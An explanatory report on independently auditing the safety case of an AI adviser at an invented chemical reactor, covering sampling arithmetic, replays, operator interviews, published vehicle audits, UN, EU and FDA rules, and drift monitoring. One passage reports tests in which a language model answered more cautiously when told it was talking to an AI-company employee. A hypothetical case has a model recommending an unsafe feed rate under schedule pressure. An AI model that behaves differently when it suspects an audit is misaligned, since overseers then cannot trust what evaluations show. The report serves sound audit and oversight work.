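The auditor has to define a defect before sampling the action records. A record might count as defective if any field was filled in after the decision or differs from the raw data by more than the instrument's error. An auditor who finds no defects in 59 randomly chosen records can claim with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of all the records are defective, by the same arithmetic as for failure-free tests of the adviser.

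That calculation treats the set of records as very large. The reactor produces only 200 a year, and each record checked leaves fewer in which a defect could hide. If two of the 200 are defective, the chance that a sample of *n* misses both is

(200 − *n*)(199 − *n*) / (200 × 199).

This first falls below 5% at *n* = 155.

| Claim, if the sample has no defects | Very large set | 200 records |
|---|---|---|
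| Fewer than 5% are defective | 59 | 51 |
| Fewer than 1% are defective | 299 | 155 |

An auditor who has to check 155 records may as well check all 200, which makes statistics unnecessary. A program can recompute the numerical fields for the whole year in minutes. Sampling is still useful for checks that take a person's time, such as whether the reason an operator gave for refusing makes sense.

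If one of the 59 records is defective, the auditor can claim only that fewer than about 8% of the whole set are. Checking a few more records until the percentage looks better would be cheating. To allow for one defect, the auditor has to plan for it from the start and check 93 records to support the 5% claim in a large set.

The auditor, not the company, must draw the sample. If ten of 200 records are defective, a random sample of 59 has about a 97% chance of including at least one of them, but a company choosing the 59 could leave out all ten. The auditor should also draw a sample from the valve's own log, to catch feed changes that have no action record.

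Random sampling is poor at finding rare dangers. Five years of records contain about 1,000 recommendations. If 1 in 1,000 is dangerous, a random sample of 59 has about a 6% chance of including it. The Civil Aviation Authority asks whoever plans an assessment to choose among aims such as finding the most serious errors and gaining confidence in the predicted safety performance. The reactor's auditor needs to do both, with a different sample for each.

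The auditor also checks every record in which the operator refused the recommendation, set a different feed rate or continued past a stop condition, and every record in which the trip's own sensor showed the vessel within a degree of the 90 °C stop. Suppose 20 of a year's 200 records meet these criteria, and the auditor checks all 20 and a random sample of 59 from the other 180, finding defects in four of the 20 and none of the 59.

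Reporting "4 defects in 79 records, or 5%" would combine the random sample with the selected records. The random sample shows with 95% confidence that at most 7 of the 180 records outside the selected group are defective. Among the selected records, where reliability matters most, one in five is unreliable, perhaps because operators fill in the forms late when they are busy with a hot vessel.

### Recomputing and replaying

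For each record, the auditor recalculates the entries from the raw readings. The ISA Working Group's 2016 guidance ranks judging whether a result is plausible below repeating the calculation, doing it by a different method, or testing how sensitive the answer is.

The amount of unreacted reagent shows why a different method helps. One record puts this amount at 6 kg. According to the flow meter, 40 kg of reagent entered the vessel in the ten minutes before the recommendation. The coolant carried away 57,000 kJ in that time while the vessel's temperature stayed level. The reaction releases 1,500 kJ per kilogram of reagent, so only 38 kg reacted and 2 kg accumulated. If the vessel held 6 kg at the start, it held 8 kg when the operator accepted the step, which is more than the 6 kg the boundary condition allows.

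The auditor should not announce a violation yet. The missing 5 kW of heat changes the coolant's temperature rise by only about a quarter of a degree. A slightly inaccurate thermometer or heat lost through the walls could explain the gap. If the same gap appears in many records, the company needs to take laboratory samples.

Before replaying a recommendation, the auditor confirms that the model file is the version named in the record by comparing its fingerprint with one that the company deposited with an outside party at the time. A replay that produces the recorded answer shows only that the record is accurate, so the auditor should also change one input at a time. The software should withhold the recommendation if the vessel is at 77 °C, or if there are 9 kg of unreacted reagent. Barrett and colleagues also ask developers to let trusted reviewers run evaluations themselves and test the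 system under changed conditions.

An adviser built on a general-purpose language model may respond differently to an auditor than to an operator. Krywko describes tests in which Transluce, a nonprofit AI laboratory, kept the tasks the same but changed who the model was told it was talking to. The effects were small on average, but the model tended to answer more cautiously when told it was talking to an employee of an AI company. A replay should therefore use the plant's exact prompt, with nothing in it to suggest an audit. Chiodo wants auditors to sample a model's behaviour when it has no sign of being watched. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that sampling doesn't let anyone anticipate new problems. At the reactor, the year's records already show how the adviser ordinarily behaves, so the auditor can spend the replay time on conditions that have not occurred.

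### Triggering the stops and interviewing operators

The company will have certificates for its trips, but the auditor should see one stop the feed. The plant's staff can demonstrate this safely during a shutdown, with water in the vessel and the feed line. The auditor picks the moment and asks them to switch off a cooling pump. A flow meter shows how long the feed takes to stop, which is at most one minute according to the safety case. The vessel's level shows how much arrives after the valve has shut. If the vessel gains 2 kg after that point, the suspicion about the pipe was right. Water gives off no heat, so this test covers the detection, wiring and valve but not the temperature calculation.

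Documents and tests don't show what operators do on an ordinary shift. "These auditors need access to people, primarily," Chiodo told Krywko, adding that a million documents are as useless as none. The auditor should talk to operators from every shift without their managers present, and ask about specific events, such as the last recommendation they refused. It also helps to show them an old record with the decision hidden and ask what they would do. The auditor can then compare their answers with the logs. An operator may sincerely say that he always checks the coolant flow, while the screen's log shows that he accepts most recommendations without opening the coolant page.

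Auditors who spend a long time at the plant find such conversations easier, but they also become friends with the people they are examining. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, calls Amodei's plan for auditors who work alongside employees "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Repeated short visits by a changing team would reduce that risk, but the auditors would know the plant less well.

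### Findings and repairs

The Civil Aviation Authority grades a concern as a *deficiency* if it would make the safety case unacceptable if it remained, and as a *comment* if it is less serious. The 2 kg in the reactor's pipe is a deficiency because it takes the vessel past the safety limit. A confusing label in the hazard log is a comment, unless it could lead someone to the wrong valve. The ISA Working Group's code advises against reporting trivial points that distract from important ones. If the company answers a query with facts missing from the safety case, the auditor should record a finding that the case needs them, because later readers will not have the company's reply.

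The code also requires assessors to separate fact from opinion. For example, "the feed stopped 50 seconds after the pump" is a fact, while "the trip is fast enough" is an opinion that depends on the heat calculation, which the report should include.

The auditor does not design the repair. The company could move the valve next to the vessel or lower the trip's setting by a degree. If the auditor chose between these options, they would have to check their own idea at the next audit. The code allows general advice, such as how to interpret a standard, but warns that recommending a specific safeguard could compromise independence.

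Once the company says it has fixed a problem, the auditor should repeat the failed test and check what else the change affected. Lowering the trip's setting, for example, will cause more false stops. ONR looks for boards that can see the actions arising from independent challenge and track them to completion. If the company rejects a serious finding, under the code the assessor should inform whoever is responsible for the system's safety and, where appropriate, the safety authority.

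### An audit that misses the danger

Suppose the adviser's supplier hires a firm that specialises in testing AI. The contract covers "adviser 3.2", which leaves out the pipe, the valve and the trips. The plant sends 59 completed records, all of accepted recommendations and all from the winter, when the coolant is cold. The testers recompute every field and find no errors. One record describes a vessel at 80 °C with 45 kg of unreacted reagent. A chemical engineer would recognise that this vessel is cool and overfilled, and that the temperature trip cannot protect it. The testers see only that the temperature is 20 °C below the limit, so they raise no concern about the record, and they conclude in their report that the reactor's AI is safe.

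Chiodo argues that an audit team must include every role on the development team, because it can't audit the work of a role it lacks. The team auditing the reactor would need at least a chemical engineer, a control systems specialist, someone who understands machine learning and someone who studies how operators work. Long experience can also make assessors less careful, and the Civil Aviation Authority warns them against checking a system less rigorously because it seems familiar.

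Even with that team, 59 records chosen by the plant could not support an overall percentage of matching records, let alone a verdict on the reactor. The testers' evidence supports only this statement: "In 59 records that the company selected, the entries matched the raw data."

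## What published audits and approval rules have covered

Self-driving vehicles have the clearest public record of independent safety case audits, and of approval rules built around safety cases. They are an imperfect model for an AI adviser because the software steers and brakes by itself, without a person accepting or rejecting each decision. Much of the method still applies to recommendations, including arguing for safety within stated conditions, testing inside and at the edge of those conditions, and monitoring afterwards. But the invented reactor's safety case also needs a claim about how many dangerous recommendations operators reject, and an audit of a driverless truck does little to support that claim because the truck has no equivalent check.

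### TÜV SÜD's audits of Waymo

In November 2025, the self-driving car company Waymo announced that TÜV SÜD, a German testing and certification company, had completed two audits over several months. One covered Waymo's program for writing and managing its safety case, and the other its remote assistance, in which a car asks a person for help in an unusual situation.

Waymo says that for the first audit, TÜV SÜD reviewed its policy documents on creating claims, identifying evidence and managing the whole process. The auditors also interviewed staff to check that they applied the policies consistently. They compared the program with ISO 15026-2, the international standard on assurance cases, and with the industry consortium AVSC's best practice for assessing safety cases. According to Waymo, the program satisfied both.

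This finding concerns how Waymo produces its claims and does not establish whether they are true. A similar audit of the reactor might check that the claim "the trips keep the vessel at or below 100 °C" has an owner, supporting evidence and a review date. The program could pass this audit while 2 kg of reagent sat unnoticed in the pipe below the valve. The audit would still be useful because a claim without an owner is likely to go out of date.

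In the remote assistance audit, which included a site visit of several days, TÜV SÜD found that training and working practices followed another AVSC best practice. Here the person advises and the machine decides, which is the reverse of the arrangement at the reactor. Waymo says that its software stays in control at all times and does not rely solely on the person's input. An auditor could test that claim by having assistants give wrong answers on a simulator and counting how often the car acts on them, much as the reactor's owner inserts bad recommendations to test its operators. Waymo did not report such a rate in its announcement.

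The announcement of Waymo's audit names the standards, outlines the methods and reports the favourable conclusions. It doesn't give the number of interviews, list individual findings or mention anything Waymo had to correct, so readers can't tell whether the program was sound from the start or was fixed during the audit. Waymo published its safety case methodology in 2023, which lets outsiders judge the method but not how well the company applied it.

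### Edge Case's review of Aurora

The review of Aurora, which operates driverless trucks in Texas, went further into the argument itself. In June 2026, Aurora announced that Edge Case, an engineering firm that specialises in the safety of autonomous systems, had spent three months on its safety case. Trucknews' *Third-party audit endorses Aurora's autonomous trucking safety case* reports that Edge Case examined the overall structure and a "representative sample" of the evidence. It compared them with guidance from NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, and with three industry references:

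- UL 4600, a standard for the safety cases of autonomous products
- ISO 26262, a standard for the functional safety of vehicle electronics
- AVSC's framework for safety cases

Edge Case concluded that the safety case was "well-structured, substantively aligned with industry best practices, and actively maintained". This is an assessment of the safety case, not of how often the trucks crash or whether that rate is acceptable. Aurora's chief safety officer, Nat Beuse, concluded more broadly that the audit had confirmed the "exceptionally strong foundation" of the technology. A good argument with sound evidence does support confidence in the trucks, but only as far as the auditors checked the evidence.

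Trucknews does not report the size of the sample or who chose it. If a safety case rests on 1,000 pieces of evidence and 10 are unsound, a random sample of 100 would miss all 10 about one time in three.

Aurora disclosed that its chief executive, Chris Urmson, sits on Edge Case's board. It said that he took no part in selecting the project and did not review or influence the findings. Even without direct interference, a conflict of interest remains, because a board normally oversees the chief executive, so the head of Edge Case answers to a board that includes the head of the company being audited. Edge Case's staff would know this even if Urmson said nothing. Aurora deserves credit for the disclosure, which lets readers discount the result, but a second review by a firm with no such tie would be better evidence.

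| Audit | What the auditor examined | What remains to be shown about the vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo's safety case program | Policies and how staff apply them | That the claims produced under the policies are true |
| Waymo's remote assistance | Training and working practices | That cars respond safely when help is late or wrong |
| Aurora's safety case | Structure and a sample of the evidence | That the remaining evidence is sound and the trucks perform on the road as it predicts |

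Neither Waymo's announcement nor the Trucknews article mentions the auditors testing a vehicle. Such tests would have added direct evidence, although a few days on a test track could not show that the crash rate is low.

### What the UN driving rules require

Waymo and Aurora chose to have these audits, but on 24 June 2026 the UN's forum for vehicle regulations voted for rules that will make outside checks compulsory in many countries. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains that the rules come in two versions with a shared technical basis. UN Regulation No. 185 binds the countries that apply it, and they recognise one another's approvals. The EU, Japan and South Korea belong to this system. The Global Technical Regulation is a template for a wider group that includes the United States, China and Canada, each of which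 decides whether to write it into national law.

According to electrive's *UNECE adopts regulatory framework for fully autonomous vehicles* (2026), the rules provide a framework on which states can base their own vehicle approvals. They apply to systems that can perform the whole driving task under specified conditions, including those that may ask a person to take over. Simpler driver assistance, such as adaptive cruise control, has separate rules. An equivalent rule for chemical plants would cover the reactor's AI adviser only after the company connected it to the valve.

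Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, another law firm's analysis, describes the January 2026 draft in detail. Its main duties are still in the version that the forum adopted:

| Duty | What the manufacturer must do | Nearest equivalent at the reactor |
|---|---|---|
| Safety case | Show with claims, arguments and evidence that the system is free from unreasonable risk | The company's safety case |
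| Safety management system | Manage safety from development to use on the road, with regular independent audits by insiders and outsiders | Procedures for training, updates and record-keeping |
| Credible testing | Combine simulation, track tests and road tests, and show how far the simulation can be trusted | Tests of the adviser, partly on a simulator |
| Monitoring in service | Investigate and report safety-relevant events, and use them to improve the list of hazards | Comparison of predicted and observed peaks |
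| Data storage | Record safety-related data, protected against tampering | Action records and the valve's log |

The audits of the management system resemble TÜV SÜD's work at Waymo. The authority's review of the safety case resembles Edge Case's work at Aurora, except that the authority can also demand demonstrations, audits or further tests. In a country that follows Regulation No. 185, an outside authority can therefore refuse approval.

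Later amendments were mostly small. GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) lists many corrections to numbering and punctuation, but also changes to data recording and to what the vehicle does when it can't continue normally. The forum's March session report, which GlobalAutoRegs reproduces, says the rules rely more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods with a pass mark.

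The draft requires, for example, that "the driving behaviour of the ADS [automated driving system] shall not cause a collision", but it sets no numerical limit. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reports that the system must drive at least as well as a competent human. A manufacturer must first define that human, and a tired commuter would be an easier standard to meet than a careful professional.

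Even with an agreed standard, it would take years of driving alone to show that a vehicle meets it. If competent drivers cause one death per 100 million miles, then by the same arithmetic as for the reactor's adviser, a manufacturer would need about 300 million miles without a death to claim, with 95% confidence, that its vehicles do no worse. A fleet of 1,000 vehicles, each covering 50,000 miles a year, would take six years to drive that far. The approval authority therefore has to decide mainly on argument, simulation and less serious events, and monitoring in service has to show whether that decision was right.

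An assessor can check a precise requirement with a table of test results. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) cites the required distance to the vehicle ahead in an earlier UN driving regulation as an example. For a general requirement with no strict metric, the manufacturer has to describe how the system responds in relevant scenarios and support its argument with quantified evidence. At the reactor, "never recommend more than 4.6 kg/min" is a precise requirement. "Respond appropriately to abnormal conditions" is a general one, and two competent assessors could disagree about whether the system meets it even after seeing the same tests.

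### How the UN rules would work in practice

The forum's experts are writing a guidance document to make such judgements more consistent. It adds no obligations. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026) describes a draft that the experts still meant to restructure before a meeting in September 2026. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) summarises the working papers behind it, which include several proposals that would also be useful for an AI adviser:

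- Assessors choose scenarios for their own confirmatory tests, which may be inside, at the edge of or outside the conditions for which the manufacturer designed the system.
- If a vehicle collides with something during the manufacturer's road tests or the confirmatory tests, the manufacturer must find the root cause. If the driving system contributed, the manufacturer must show before approval how it has dealt with the cause.
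- Tests with users should include people like those who will use the system, and should not rely only on engineers.

For the reactor, the last proposal would rule out a trial in which only the adviser's developers judged its recommendations. The developers know the adviser's weaknesses and would probably catch more errors than a night-shift operator.

The papers also show gaps in the checks. A test laboratory does not need accreditation under ISO/IEC 17025, the usual standard for laboratory competence. TÜV SÜD's audit of Waymo against an industry practice covers remote assistance, which the working group listed among the subjects that the first version of the UN rules leaves for later.

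GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) records that Switzerland asked whether the draft's requirements on an authority's competence also apply to authorities that receive an approval from abroad. The British representative replied that they apply only to the authority that grants the approval. Mutual recognition spares every country from repeating the same work, but a poor first assessment in one country could put a vehicle on roads in many others.

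After the June vote, Regulation No. 185 still had to go through a six-month objection period. Under a notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, it will count as adopted and enter into force on the same day, around 30 January 2027, unless more than one-fifth of the countries in the agreement object. A country may also accept the regulation but give notice that it won't start applying it then. UN News had expected it to enter into force about a month after the vote, which was too early.

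A manufacturer can already apply for approval in the EU under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which covers the automated driving systems of fully automated vehicles. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a country in the wider group is expected to begin its national process, and must notify the forum in writing if it decides it can't incorporate the rules. Sidley thinks the United States almost certainly won't copy the text into its regulations, though the text may still influence what American regulators consider credible evidence.

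In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, the FIA, which represents motoring organisations and governs international motor sport, welcomed the vote to adopt the rules but called them a beginning rather than "the definitive validation" of the technology. This is fair, because no authority has yet approved a vehicle under Regulation No. 185.

### Approval where AI gives advice

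Other regimes may cover an AI system whose output a person accepts or rejects, but they define their scope differently. Britain's nuclear regulator defines it by the plant, Europe's aviation proposals by the relationship between the AI and the person, and EU product law by the AI's function or use.

| Regime | Must an outsider check? | What the check covers | From when |
|---|---|---|---|
| ONR, British nuclear sites | Yes, though ONR examines a sample and concentrates on the greatest hazards | The site's safety case, including any AI that affects it | Already in force |
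| EASA's proposals, EU aviation | Yes, as part of EASA's ordinary approval work, if the proposals become rules | How the developer trained and tested the AI, and how people work with it | No binding date |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Yes, for certain machine-learning systems that perform safety functions | Those systems only, not the rest of the machine | 20 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, safety components in listed infrastructure | No, the provider assesses itself | The provider's quality management and technical documents | 2 December 2027 |
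| EU AI Act, safety components in products that already need an outside check | Generally yes | The Act's requirements, together with those for the product | 2 August 2028 |

The operator of a nuclear site needs a licence, and its conditions already require arrangements for producing and assessing safety cases. When ONR concluded that a wider range of AI uses can go ahead under existing rules, it did not create a new approval for AI. If an AI adviser recommended changes to a reactor's cooling, the operator would have to justify the adviser's effect on the plant, and people who had not written the justification would have to challenge it. For the most significant changes, ONR can withhold permission. This approach suits AI advisers because nobody can avoid scrutiny by pointing out that the AI only makes suggestions. Its weakness is that the depth of the check depends on how significant the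 operator judges the change to be, so an operator who calls the adviser "information only" may attract much less scrutiny than the risk warrants.

In November 2025, EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, published its first proposed specifications for trustworthy AI for comment. They build on its earlier classification, in which the lowest level is AI that assists people, including by helping them choose an action, and the next is AI that works in a team with people. Software that suggests an alternative airport to a pilot would belong to one of these levels, so an assessment would need to cover the pilot's response as well as the software's accuracy. That is the right scope, given how many pilots in the simulator experiment followed a recommendation that ignored traffic. Further rules would have to apply the proposals to particular areas of aviation.

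The Machinery Regulation is narrower. It requires manufacturers to have a government-designated outside body assess any safety component with "self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning, or any such system built into a machine. The wording is clearest for a system that keeps learning in use, and its application to a model that its developer trained once and then froze is debatable. If a machine-learning program replaced the reactor's temperature trip, and the equipment fell under the regulation, the outside assessment could be required. The adviser performs no safety function, so its recommendations would probably not need that assessment, even though they determine how often the trip has to act.

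Under the AI Act, a part of a product or system can count as a safety component if its failure would endanger people. An AI adviser at a waterworks might meet that test, but the provider would still assess compliance itself. The reactor's adviser may fall outside the Act's high-risk uses. None of the regimes in the table would clearly require an outsider to check it, even though a wrong recommendation could overheat the vessel. An audit would happen only if the company chose to commission one, or if its insurer or the general workplace safety regulator pressed for one.

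### Who decides what the public reads

A company that commissions its own audit can usually choose whether to announce the result. If ten companies commission audits, four receive bad reports and only the other six publish, the public sees six passes out of six. The favourable announcements from Waymo and Aurora are therefore weak evidence about how audits of self-driving vehicles usually turn out.

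In autumn 2026, the argument over publication moved to the developers of the most capable AI models. In a Financial Express opinion column, a start-up investor accuses Anthropic and OpenAI of wanting independent scrutiny only if evaluators don't decide what the public learns. But the column also reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants evaluators to publish key findings without editorial control and that OpenAI has called for editorial independence, so by its account both companies accept the principle.

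Redaction is unresolved. According to Krywko, Anthropic would keep the right to redact. The columnist would allow a company to correct errors, submit more evidence and identify information that creates a credible security risk. An independent reviewer with security expertise could decide what to withhold. The published version would still include the evaluator's conclusion, the reasons for any redactions and a note of any serious disagreement.

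In a hypothetical case, an evaluator tells a model that a plant is behind schedule, and the model recommends an unsafe feed rate in 12 of 100 tests. The developer says the prompts came from a customer and are proprietary. If the developer can remove the prompts without anyone else's approval, readers see the 12% failure rate but can't judge whether the tests were realistic. If it can also withhold the failure rate as proprietary, readers see nothing useful. Under the columnist's plan, the conclusion would stay in the report, and readers would at least know what was missing and whether the evaluator objected.

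There is a reasonable case for giving the company some control. It may recognise that a harmless-looking detail would help an attacker, and it may refuse to show evaluators its most sensitive material if it can't prevent publication. But these reasons support letting the company request redactions more than letting it decide on them. It would be better for an independent reviewer to decide, as the columnist suggests, provided the company doesn't choose the reviewer after seeing the findings.

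Evaluators also need access before they can publish anything. The UK Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee examined this in its November 2026 report, *Guardrails for Growth*. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*, developers told the committee that they would not release unsafe models. The committee also heard that companies use different safety thresholds, judge for themselves whether they have met them, and do not have to give independent evaluators access.

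The committee wants an AI Safety and Security Bill and a new regulator, separate from the government's AI Security Institute. The regulator could require independent verification of safety claims, pause high-risk training and testing, and delay or prohibit deployment. Developers of designated high-risk systems would have to give evaluators meaningful access. These are recommendations to the government and are not yet law.

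They would fill a gap another parliamentary committee had already identified. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* says that British regulators lack the power to test AI systems before release, and that developers cooperate with the AI Security Institute voluntarily. It adds that existing laws apply mainly when someone uses an AI system, which leaves responsibility with the users rather than the designers. If the reactor's owner bought an adviser built on a general-purpose model, it would have to answer for the adviser's safety without any legal right to see how the developer had tested the model.

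The Business Committee lists ten critical weaknesses in British safeguards, including the lack of legal powers to access models and of independent verification. The list does not include control over the publication of findings. If a new law guaranteed access but left publication to private contracts, a regulator might learn that a model gives unsafe advice while operators of the plants that use it remain unaware.

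## Keeping the safety case valid after changes

The safety case for the invented reactor covers adviser 3.2, the current valve and cooling pumps, one reagent, and the operators who took the tests with inserted errors. Most of these will probably change within a few years. After each change, the company has to work out which of its evidence still applies.

### Why retraining loses more evidence than a repair

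When engineers lower the feed cap from 4.8 to 4.6 kg/min in a conventional program, they only have to repeat the tests that involve the cap. But retraining the adviser can change its answer to any input.

If the supplier retrains the model to improve its predictions with warm coolant, it may start to misjudge steps at 79 °C with cold coolant. Adelard considers such side effects infeasible to predict, and notes that even the order of the training data can significantly affect the resulting model, so it expects any change to the training to require complete revalidation.

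Comparing the two versions recovers some of the lost evidence, but not enough. If both give the same recommendation for 1,000 plant states stored over five years, the company can claim with 95% confidence that the versions differ in no more than 0.3% of similar states. If 1 in 1,000 of the old version's recommendations was dangerous, up to 4 in 1,000 of the new version's could be.

The 3 °C error margin is easier to recover. Engineers can run the new version on the readings from past steps, have it predict the peak temperature for the feed the operator actually set, and compare the prediction with the peak that followed. This works only if the supplier kept those steps out of the training data. The supplier will want to train on the newest records, so the company should withhold some before each retraining.

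### From the change to the new version's release

The company first looks for the claims that a change affects:

| Change | Claims to re-examine | Evidence to renew | Evidence that survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained adviser | Rate of dangerous recommendations; error margin; share of bad recommendations that operators catch | Tests across the validity range; inserted errors like those the new version makes | Tests of the feed cap and both trips |
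| New feed valve | How fast the feed stops; how closely it matches the setting | Full trip tests; comparison with a flow meter | Tests of whether operators notice bad recommendations |
| New operators | Share of bad recommendations that operators catch | Tests with inserted errors | Tests of the adviser and trips |
| Reagent 10% stronger | Almost every claim about heat | Hazard calculations, then tests of the adviser | The temperature at which the trip acts and the time the valve takes to close |

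The stronger reagent weakens the safety case most, even though the software has not changed. Each kilogram of unreacted reagent can now warm the vessel by 0.55 °C instead of 0.5 °C. With the one-minute valve, the limit on unreacted reagent falls from 7 kg to about 6.4 kg. At 4.6 kg/min the vessel holds 6.9 kg of unreacted reagent, so the temperature trip no longer protects it. Adelard says that a change elsewhere in the plant can also make the existing training and test data unsuitable, in which case the AI needs an update too.

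Once a new version has passed its tests, the company can try it in *shadow running*, where it receives live readings and its recommendations go into a log that operators don't see. In August 2026, the FDA issued a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI (FDA, 2026). The FDA paper includes shadow deployment among the possible forms of evidence, according to Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

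Shadow running can reveal missing readings, wrong units and unexpected disagreements without endangering anyone. An engineer still has to examine each disagreement, because the trial only shows the results of steps the operator took. If the operator follows the old version to 4.4 kg/min, nobody learns what would have happened at the new version's 4.6. A trial from January to March would include about 50 recommendations but no warm coolant, the condition that prompted the retraining.

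Someone who did not make the change should then approve both it and a revised safety case that names the new version. A company with several reactors should install the change on one first. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* describes two updates that show how fast a mistake can spread. In July 2024, a faulty configuration update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, a bad software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million.

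The company should also keep the complete old version of the adviser, including its settings, and rehearse restoring it in case it has to reverse the update. But if the supplier retrained the adviser because the reagent had changed, the old version will give wrong advice about the new reagent. The only safe option may then be to run the reactor without an adviser.

### Approving changes in advance

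If an outside body had to approve every retraining, improvements could take a long time to reach users. US law lets makers of medical devices apply for approval of some changes before they make them, through a *predetermined change control plan*. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides the plan into three parts:

- The *description of modifications* lists a limited number of specific changes that the maker can test. It also states whether they will happen automatically and whether every device will get them.
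- The *modification protocol* explains how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release it, with pass marks fixed in advance.
- The *impact assessment* weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the maker will control the risks.

If FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the maker can make those changes without a new application.

One of its hypothetical examples closely resembles the reactor. Software recommends ventilator settings, and a healthcare provider enters them. The plan allows the maker to retrain the model for patients with a particular condition, for whom there was originally too little data. If the new version passes the agreed tests, the maker can release it. In a second scenario, the maker has to judge the results against a different reference standard from the one in the protocol. The plan covers the retraining but not this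 way of testing it, so the maker needs a new authorisation.

Even an improvement can fall outside the plan. In another example, a maker retrains software that detects when a patient becomes unstable and finds that it can now predict instability. The maker can't advertise this ability under the plan, which contains no method for testing predictions.

FDA recommends comparing each new version with both the original device and the latest version. If the maker compared each version only with the latest one, and allowed it to detect up to 2 percentage points fewer dangerous cases, five successive versions could pass while the detection rate fell from 95% to 85%. With the same allowance, the second version would fail a comparison with the original because it would be 4 points below it.

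If a version fails, the maker records the failure and does not release it. The maker may test again if it traces the failure to a cause unrelated to the plan. This exception needs strict control because a bad version with a 5% chance of passing one test has a 14% chance of passing at least one of three.

*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* describes how Fibresolve, which helps doctors diagnose a lung-scarring disease, was updated under its authorised plan. The retrained version had to meet the original targets for sensitivity and specificity on data from patients whose records were not used in training. The developers also had to show that it did no worse than the previous version in subgroups of patients.

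The current edition, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), keeps the same three parts. Few makers use these plans. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found them in 28 of the 168 devices authorised in 2024 (16.7%), and 15 of the 28 were in radiology. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports on research covering 2023 to 2025 that described the low use as a "missed opportunity". That may be true, though a maker that rarely retrains its model has little reason to write a plan. FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* lists final guidance on change control plans for medical devices in general.

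A similar plan for the reactor could allow yearly retraining on data from the same plant, with the same inputs and feed cap. Each retrained version would have to keep the error margin at or below 3 °C, or 5 °C with warm coolant. The plan should exclude a different reagent or a connection to the valve, because these change the hazards. The plan's tests could not show that only 1 recommendation in 1,000 is dangerous, so the company should not relax the trip's reliability requirement when a new version passes them.

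### Signs that the case is expiring

A safety case can also become invalid without any deliberate change. Scale builds up in the cooling pipes, sensors degrade and summers get warmer. Adelard says that an AI trained on a narrow range of conditions may be more accurate within that range but more vulnerable to such drift.

The UN driving rules require manufacturers to monitor vehicles in service, and the company can do the same for the reactor using its action records. The normal number of refusals in this table is invented. If nothing had changed, each count in the third column would occur in no more than about 1% of years.

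| Indicator, per 200 recommendations | Normal | Review at | Possible cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendations outside the validity range | 2 | 7 | Warmer weather or a new production schedule |
| Peaks above the 95% bound | 10 | 18 | Stronger reagent or scale in the pipes |
| Recommendations that operators refuse or alter | 20 | 31 | Operators know something that the adviser's data omit |
| Steps that reach the 90 °C stop | 4 | 10 | Weaker cooling than the adviser assumes |

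A sharp fall in refusals also deserves a review, because operators may have stopped checking.

In the second row, if 5% of bounds are missed, 200 recommendations should give about 10 misses, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.05 × 0.95), or about 3. At that rate, the chance of 18 or more misses is about 1%. A company that counts 18 should therefore stop relying on the 5% figure until it has reviewed the claim.

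The count doesn't show that the plant has changed. The engineers calculated the margin from only 199 past steps, so the true miss rate could have been 8% from the start. At that rate, about one year in three would have 18 or more misses. The stated 5% would still be wrong, but the engineers would need to widen the margin rather than search for a fault.

### Why a yearly count is too slow

Suppose a stronger reagent arrives nine months into the year, after 150 recommendations, and raises the miss rate from 5% to 20% for the remaining 50. The expected number of misses for the year is 7.5 + 10 = 17.5, so the count has only about an even chance of reaching 18, because it includes nine months at the lower rate.

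A running test, which statisticians call a *cumulative sum* or CUSUM, gives recent misses more influence. The software keeps a score *S* and updates it after each completed step:

*S*ₙ = max(0, *S*ₙ₋₁ + *w*),

where *w* is +8 if the peak exceeded the bound and −1 if it didn't. The company reviews the claim when the score reaches 25. Starting from zero, four misses within 11 steps are enough.

The weights come from comparing a miss rate of 20% with one of 5%. A miss is four times as likely at the higher rate, so its weight is ln 4 = 1.39. A bound that holds is slightly less likely at the higher rate, so its weight is ln(0.80/0.95) = −0.17. A miss therefore counts about eight times as much as a bound that holds. The floor at zero prevents a long run of good results from hiding later misses.

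| | True miss rate 5% | True miss rate 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of steps before the alarm | About 1,300 | About 28 |
| Time at 200 steps a year | Six and a half years | Seven weeks |

The test takes longer to detect a small rise, so the yearly count is still worth keeping. Seven weeks is also a long time to run on the wrong reagent, so the company should first test any change it can measure directly, such as the strength of a delivery, and not wait for misses.

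### Incidents and near misses

Anyone reviewing an incident report should ask which claim in the safety case would have to be false for the incident to happen. Suppose an operator types a feed rate of 6.4 kg/min instead of 4.6, and a colleague corrects it within a minute, so the vessel barely warms. The feed still reached 6.4 kg/min, so the cap must apply to the adviser's output but not to what operators enter. Even though nobody was hurt, that near miss is a defeater for any claim that the cap limits the feed itself.

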